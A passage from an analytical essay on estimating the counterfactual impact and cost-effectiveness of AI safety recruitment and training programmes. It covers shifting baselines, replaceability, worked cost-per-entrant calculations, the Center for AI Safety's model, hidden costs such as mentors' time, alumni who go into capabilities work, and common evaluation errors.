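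The programme can add as many people as before with a much smaller proportional effect. It used to triple the rate of entry. With 4 per cent entering unaided, raising the rate by half, to 6 per cent, would add the same 20 people. But if the programme's main effect was to tell people something they now learn from the news, the last column is more realistic, and each added person costs $10,000.

The number of entrants also has to be adjusted for replaceability. If the programme adds 50 people instead of 20, but *r* falls from 0.6 to 0.2 because they compete for the same few posts, the field gains the equivalent of 10 people instead of 12.

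Selective programmes need particular care because the people they admit may be much more likely than the average person they reach to enter the field unaided. Suppose a fellowship takes 60 people from a pool of 600 in one year and from 1,500 two years later. If it favours applicants who have already done research on AI safety, it will find more of them in the larger pool. The share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway could rise sharply, even if most applicants were no more likely to do so than before.

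### What the evidence can settle

80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to advanced language models and the interest they created, but does not think AI safety would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. Its main evidence is Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, which mostly recorded influences from 2020 to 2022 and so covers almost none of the period in which public attention could have made a difference. People who entered the field in 2025 might have named either the same groups or news stories as influences.

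The field's earlier growth gives 80,000 Hours' view some support. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on the problem in 2017. If there were about 35 then and 400 in 2022, as McAleese estimates, the field grew by over 60 per cent a year while the public was paying little attention. From 2022 to 2025 it grew by about 40 per cent a year. So the field could grow quickly without much help from the news. But a small field can easily grow by a large percentage, and this one gained about 70 people a year in the earlier period and over 230 a year in the later one. The 2017 and 2022 estimates also come from different people, who may have used different definitions.

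Bergal, a funder, has the impression that before 2023 many more of the people now doing important work came through effective altruism, whereas newcomers today more often encounter AI safety directly. Bergal gives no figures, but this is a good reason not to assume that the effective altruism groups and conferences near the top of the 2023 survey are still as influential.

People who first encounter AI safety directly may still have been reached by the field's outreach. 80,000 Hours says that people are often introduced to the subject by *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, or by its own podcast and video programme, AI in Context. People in the field made all three. When BlueDot estimates what its course adds, it should count someone who would have entered the field anyway after watching one of these videos as unaffected by the course. A funder estimating what all outreach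 adds should count that person as affected, because the video would not exist without outreach.

Figures on how each year's participants first heard about AI risk would help, but no AI safety programme seems to have published them. The closest are in MATS's analysis of its 2026 applications, which covers what applicants had already done in AI safety and for how long, but not where they first heard about the subject. Applicants answered the question about duration in free text, and only 1,235 answers from 2,203 applicants were usable. A fault in the form also made many answers about particular courses and research programmes unreliable.

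The MATS data suggest that newcomers can compete. In pairs of one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant had been involved in AI safety for longer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in made even less difference. Someone who became interested because of an event in 2026 may therefore have a reasonable chance of a place if their research skills are good enough.

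### Which kinds of outreach the change affects most

The baseline, the rate at which people would enter the field unaided, has probably risen more for some kinds of outreach than for others. This is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured the increases.

| Kind of outreach | Rise in the baseline | Number of people added, compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that AI could be catastrophic | Large | Probably lower for each person reached |
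| Showing concerned people what they can do | Moderate | Probably higher |
| Training | Moderate, and higher at selective programmes | Uncertain, and dependent on places and jobs |
| Reaching groups that the news does not move to act | Small | Probably similar or higher |

General awareness campaigns have lost the most counterfactual impact, because news, products and politics now raise much of the same awareness. A student magazine article explaining why some scientists fear AI would have been new to most readers in 2019. Material that explains how people could lose control of an AI system may still add something, since far more people are vaguely worried than understand the risk. Concern about extinction has risen by 19 percentage points among liberals since 2023 and not at all among conservatives, so a campaign aimed at conservatives has more concern left to raise. But conservatives may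 also be harder to persuade, if three years of news about AI haven't changed their minds.

Career advice, workshops and introductions to people in the field should benefit most from public attention, because it brings them concerned people who don't know what to do next. Some of these people will find a job board by themselves, and anyone can now ask a chatbot which fellowships exist. This raises the baseline somewhat, but Nadeau's story suggests that people may also need to meet somebody who does the work and takes an interest in them, which news coverage can't provide.

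The effect of public attention on the counterfactual impact of training is harder to judge. Reading about AI risk doesn't teach anyone to run experiments on a model, so people need training as much as before. But more applicants have already decided to enter the field, and they have more programmes to choose from. The larger applicant pool includes more people who would find another way in and more capable people who wouldn't, and SPAR could fill its places with either.

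News about AI risk reaches nearly everyone, but some groups rarely see a career in it. Senior engineers, lawyers and civil servants may agree that AI is dangerous but assume that the field wants only young machine learning researchers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI and pays them while they work in newsrooms. The fellowship creates a new way in for writers instead of adding to the competition for existing posts. In these groups, the rate of unaided entry was close to zero in 2021 and may not be much higher now, so nearly everyone who is recruited would not have entered otherwise, though few may enter at all.

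### What to record each year

A programme can find out how its own baseline is changing if it asks every applicant the same few questions each year, with fixed options instead of free text:

- Where did you first hear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in what year?
- What made you apply now?
- Have you applied to this programme before, and which others are you applying to this year?
- What had you already done to get into the field when you heard about this programme?

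The answers would show which kinds of outreach the news is replacing. If the share of applicants who first heard about AI risk in the news rose from 10 to 40 per cent in three years, while the share who had already applied for a job stayed at 5 per cent, people would be hearing about the problem without outreach but still not acting on it. A programme could look for a trend sooner by surveying its alumni. BlueDot Impact, for example, could ask its more than 10,000 alumni, who go back to 2021, where they first heard about AI risk.

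To measure how many people enter the field unaided, which these questions can't do, the programme has to look up people it did not admit. Each year it could draw 1,000 rejected applicants at random and check how many work in the field 18 months later. If the rate rose from 1 to 4 per cent, it would find 40 people instead of 10, which is far too large a change to be chance. With a sample of 200, it would find eight instead of two, which could be chance. SPAR now rejects enough people in a single round to do this. Kairos has used an AI agent to search for former participants with jobs in the field, then checked each result by hand, so it could run the same search on rejected applicants at little extra cost.

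The programme should compare similar people from year to year, such as computer science students who had never done anything in AI safety when they applied. Otherwise an increase in weaker applicants could make the rate of unaided entry appear to fall even if it had risen among weaker and stronger applicants alike. Some rejected applicants will have entered the field through other programmes, so the evaluator should record which applicants did. If most of those who entered did so this way, the rise in the baseline is largely due to other recruiters and would disappear if funders cut all the programmes at once.

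Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a database in which programmes share information about participants and job applicants who consent. Kairos hopes to use it to track the effects of recruitment. If the database keeps the answers people gave when they first applied, and includes people rejected by every programme, evaluators could track the baseline for much of the field without each programme running its own search.

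## Working out a full estimate

Once an evaluator has classified a programme's alumni and chosen values for *a* and *r*, the rest is arithmetic. Suppose a research fellowship spent $2 million on 100 fellows, 50 of whom work in AI safety two years later. All the inputs in this example are illustrative.

Dividing the cost by 50 gives $40,000 per person in the field. But suppose the fellowship recorded everyone's plans before it began, and outside readers used these to judge what each person would otherwise have done. They decide that 10 of the 50 are new entrants, 25 entered a year sooner because of the fellowship, and 15 are unaffected. At an *h* of 0.2, a year's earlier entry is worth 0.18 of a new entrant:

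10 + (25 × 0.18) = 14.5 entrant-equivalents, if nobody else would have done the same jobs

If *r* is 0.5, half of that is a net addition to the field:

14.5 × 0.5 = 7.25 entrant-equivalents

| What the evaluator counts | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni in the field | 50 | $40,000 |
| Alumni in the field whom the fellowship affected | 35 | $57,000 |
| Entrant-equivalents before replaceability | 14.5 | $138,000 |
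| Entrant-equivalents after replaceability | 7.25 | $276,000 |

The last figure is nearly seven times the first. It assumes that the fellowship didn't improve anyone's work. If the training made the 15 unaffected people 10 per cent more productive, it would add about 1.5 entrant-equivalents, at an *r* close to 1.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. When the number of new or brought-forward entrants changes, the number of unaffected entrants changes to keep the total at 50.

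| Input | Range | Entrant-equivalents | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement factor (*r*) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2.9 to 11.6 | $690,000 to $172,000 |
| New entrants | 5 to 20 | 4.8 to 12.3 | $421,000 to $163,000 |
| Value of entering a year sooner (*a*) | 0.05 to 0.39 | 5.6 to 9.9 | $356,000 to $203,000 |
| Brought-forward entrants | 10 to 35 | 5.9 to 8.2 | $339,000 to $245,000 |

The replacement factor affects the result most, and programmes have the least evidence for it. If staff have a week to improve the estimate, they should probably spend it asking employers about runners-up. Deciding who is a new entrant is the next most important step. Whether a particular person entered a year sooner or was unaffected matters much less, since it changes the total by only 0.09.

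If the funder cares about years of work, the choice of *h* matters more than *r*. The fellowship adds about 112 expected years, at $18,000 each, if *h* is 0.05, but only 20, at $101,000 each, if *h* is 0.5. The evaluator should report both units because the choice of unit changes which parameter matters more.

### Reporting a range

The fellowship added 1.25 entrant-equivalents if every input in the first three rows takes its low value, and 23.8 if they all take their high values. This range is too wide to be much use, and the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

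An evaluator can get a narrower range by using a spreadsheet to calculate the result for all 27 combinations of the low, central and high values of those three inputs, keeping the number of brought-forward entrants at 25, and then discarding the three highest and three lowest results. The other 21 range from 2.9 to 15.8 entrant-equivalents, at a cost of $690,000 to $127,000 each. The evaluator could report that the fellowship added about 7 entrant-equivalents, and probably between 3 and 16, and state the assumed values of *r* and *h* alongside.

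This method treats the three values of each input as equally likely and the inputs as unrelated to each other. But a crowded field would lower *r* and also mean that more people would have come anyway, so the true range is probably somewhat wider.

A funder may only need to know whether the fellowship's cost per entrant-equivalent is below the most they would pay. If their limit is $300,000, 14 of the 27 combinations meet it, so better evidence about *r* could easily change the decision. If their limit is $1 million, 25 of the 27 meet it, and more research would hardly be worthwhile.

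To get a single figure, the evaluator should divide the total cost by the average effect. The 27 combinations average 8.4 entrant-equivalents, which gives $238,000 per entrant-equivalent. Averaging the 27 costs per entrant-equivalent instead would give about $405,000, because a few combinations with tiny effects have very high costs.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety published a much more detailed model of student programmes in 2023. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. Each is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average machine learning ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which aims to make models harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs.

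The model converts other work into this unit. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. Work on a topic ten times as relevant counts ten times as much. The model adds up each participant's expected research with the programme and subtracts the research they would have done without it.

In its simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years. With the programme they would work on adversarial robustness, and without it on something of no relevance to safety:

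10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years

11.6 ÷ 0.2 = 58 research years per $1 million

This treats everyone who becomes a scientist as a new entrant. The full model uses different probabilities and topics for participants with and without each programme. It also allows for ability, changes in productivity, people leaving AI research and the declining value of later work.

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
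|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Funding a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

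The Atlas Fellowship did badly mainly because it cost so much per participant. The undergraduate course did badly because of the model's assumption that it hardly changed what its students went on to study.

The last two rows are comparisons with paying for research directly. In the model, one scientist produces 84 research years in a single year because they are ten times as able as average and have switched from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the scientist were of average ability, direct funding would buy about 17 research years per $1 million, and the student group would look eight times as good as direct funding instead of slightly worse. One reader who went through the published code found every ability setting equal to 1 and asked where the factor of ten came from.

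The Center for AI Safety called the assumptions "first-pass guesses". Staff or people who run programmes supplied most of them after a moment's thought, and staff then adjusted them to be consistent. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to check theirs. A reader asked which important inputs came from evidence, such as surveys of participants, and which from the staff's own views. Anyone who builds a model like this should answer that question beside each input.

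Moderate changes to costs and job prospects made surprisingly little difference to the results. But switching between two plausible views of how relevant different research topics are could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. The discount rate also affected the ranking. The student group, which included PhD students who would produce research soon, came first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

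The model compares participants with themselves and makes no deduction for whoever else would have won their PhD places or jobs. If *r* is 0.5, its estimates for student programmes are about twice as high as they should be. It does account for large differences in the value of people's research, which a count of entrant-equivalents ignores. The figures are now mostly of historical interest because the student group it evaluated was a composite of several groups from before 2024. Nobody seems to have published a newer model that compares AI safety recruitment programmes in this way.

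### Costs that a count leaves out

The $2 million in the invented example comes to $20,000 per fellow, which is low for an in-person fellowship. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager. For autumn, it offered $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. At those rates, three months would cost $39,000 per fellow before housing or staff. At $39,000 per fellow, the invented fellowship would cost $538,000 per entrant-equivalent.

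Recruits also give up other useful work. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked why somebody with ten years' experience in public health or feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. Another replied that they knew two doctors with backgrounds in public health who now do exceptional work on AI risks. This shows that such people can succeed in AI safety, but it doesn't show how much public health lost when they left.

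Suppose the invented fellowship's recruits would otherwise have done work worth 10 per cent as much as their AI safety work, after allowing for whoever took over their old jobs. The loss is 10 per cent of 14.5, or 1.45 entrant-equivalents. This reduces the net benefit from 7.25 to 5.8. The reduction is 20 per cent rather than 10 because replaceability has already halved the gain. The people the recruits displaced may do some good outside the field, which would offset part of the loss.

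A programme's accounts leave out the time people spend applying, including those who are rejected. If 2,000 people spend an average of five hours applying for the 100 places, they spend 10,000 hours in total, or five working years. Valued at $50 an hour, this time adds $500,000 to the cost of the fellowship. The 50 fellows who didn't end up in the field also spent three months each on the fellowship, or 12.5 years together.

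Some people give up much more than five hours. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* models a senior software engineer who donates part of her salary and considers taking six months off to look for a job in AI safety. Her donations stop while she has no income. One more application costs her about $690, whereas the field benefits from another applicant only if that person adds at least $18,000 of value a year. In one version of the model, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but people would keep joining the search until there were over 178,000.

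The inputs are illustrative, and the best number depends heavily on how much better the most talented applicants are than the rest, which nobody has measured. The model also applies mainly to people in the middle of their careers, since students have less to lose. But it correctly assumes that organisations that encourage applications don't bear the losses when applicants fail. It suggests applying for a few jobs before resigning, and treating a rejected career-change grant application as a reason to stay in one's current job.

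Mentors' time is probably the most valuable thing a fellowship uses. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in each round, and employers told MATS in late 2025 that they were short of senior people like these mentors. If each of the 100 fellows in the invented example takes three hours of a mentor's week for 12 weeks, mentors spend 3,600 hours, or 1.8 working years. If a senior researcher's year is worth three of a new entrant's, the field loses 5.4 years of a new entrant's work. An entrant-equivalent is five expected years at an *h* of 0.2, so the loss is about 1.1 entrant-equivalents, less the value of any research that mentors and fellows produce together. Subtracting this loss would count it twice if the budget already pays for the mentors' time at its full value.

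### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Some alumni of safety programmes take jobs in AI capabilities, where they may do harm by bringing dangerous systems closer. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* found 56 respondents working on alignment and one on capabilities. But in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS said that long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. They did not explain how MATS had classified the jobs. MATS had said in 2024 that it was looking up where every former fellow worked because the survey was incomplete. If the new ratio comes from that search, much of the difference may be due to people who never answered the survey or who changed jobs later.

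The 8 to 1 ratio is a raw count, and an evaluator has to correct both numbers. At that ratio, the invented fellowship would have about six alumni in capabilities work and 50 in safety. If it had caused all six to go into capabilities, it would have added six people there and only 7.25 entrant-equivalents to safety, which is close to 1 to 1. If four of the six would have worked on capabilities anyway, it added only two people to capabilities. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, argued that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI regardless, since the typical fellow was a graduate student in a technical subject and only 10 per cent were undergraduates. For the same reason, some of the fellows who went into safety would otherwise have worked on capabilities, and diverting them is an additional benefit.

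People disagree about how many capabilities researchers it would take to cancel the good done by one safety researcher. In 2023 Kidd put the number at five to ten, because he thought most capabilities researchers worked on things irrelevant to the danger, such as generating images, and that safety research had more easy problems left. The person from MATS who gave the 8 to 1 ratio now thinks the number is closer to 100, though they said 10 wasn't crazy. Neither estimate rests on data. The two people the invented fellowship added to capabilities cancel 0.2 of an entrant-equivalent if the number is 10, and two if it is 1.

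One commenter defended recruitment by imagining a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. But a better ratio does not guarantee a safer world, because 500 more capabilities researchers could also shorten the time available for safety work. Another commenter objected that some of the work counted as safety makes present-day models more reliable, and so speeds up their development, without solving the problem of controlling much smarter ones. On that view, some of the people counted as safety researchers in the 8 to 1 ratio should be counted as capabilities researchers.

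A few recruits could also matter more than all the others. One reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of early efforts to interest people in catastrophic risk, and that recruitment has probably done net harm if we count them. Others replied that anyone who blames recruitment for those companies must also credit it with the whole AI safety movement, without which the world might face the same danger less prepared. They also expected new recruits to speed up AI much less than early ones did, because so much money and talent now goes into AI anyway. That expectation seems right for a typical fellow today, but we can't tell from a ratio of jobs whether recruitment has done net harm so far.

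The invented fellowship's 7.25 entrant-equivalents fall to 4.5 after deductions of 1.45 for work given up, 1.1 for mentors' time and 0.2 for capabilities work. Including applicants' time raises the cost to $2.5 million. Each entrant-equivalent then costs roughly $550,000, twice the earlier estimate and about 14 times the original $40,000.

### Common errors

A reader can often spot mistakes in a programme's estimate without seeing the underlying data. The last column uses the invented fellowship's figures before the additional costs are included.

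| Error | What to look for in a report | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting every alumnus | The cost divided by all alumni in the field, with nothing about their plans at entry | 50 people instead of 7.25 entrant-equivalents |
| Treating non-respondents as typical | No response rate, or a percentage of respondents applied to all alumni | 80 people in the field instead of 50, if half reply and 40 of them work in it |
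| Discounting twice | A share of the credit applied to an estimate that is already counterfactual | 3.6 entrant-equivalents instead of 7.25 |
| Using an old baseline | Evidence about what people would otherwise have done that comes from much earlier cohorts | 7.25 entrant-equivalents instead of 5.2, if half the new entrants would now enter unaided a year later |
| Applying an average to marginal places | A promise that new money will achieve as much per dollar as past money | 3.6 entrant-equivalents from another $1 million, instead of perhaps 1.4 |

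In its advert for summer 2026, MATS mentions 446 past fellows and says that about 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety or security, which gives about 357 people. That may be a fair count of alumni in the field, but dividing MATS's spending by it would be making the error in the first row.

Discounting twice is harder to spot when a survey question already includes one of the discounts. If alumni estimate how much good their job does "compared with whoever would have had it otherwise", the evaluator should not multiply their answers by *r*. This error makes a programme look worse than it is, while the others usually make it look better, so a report with several errors can contain a plausible figure by accident.

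A recent evaluation can also use an old baseline. One written in 2026 may take its share of new entrants from a cohort that applied in 2021, so the reader should check when the participants applied.

The 1.4 in the last row is based on the assumptions that the next 50 fellows would include two new entrants and eight people brought forward by a year, and that *r* would be 0.4 because more fellows would be competing for the same jobs. A programme that asks for money to expand should make its own version of this calculation, using what it knows about the applicants it narrowly rejected last time.
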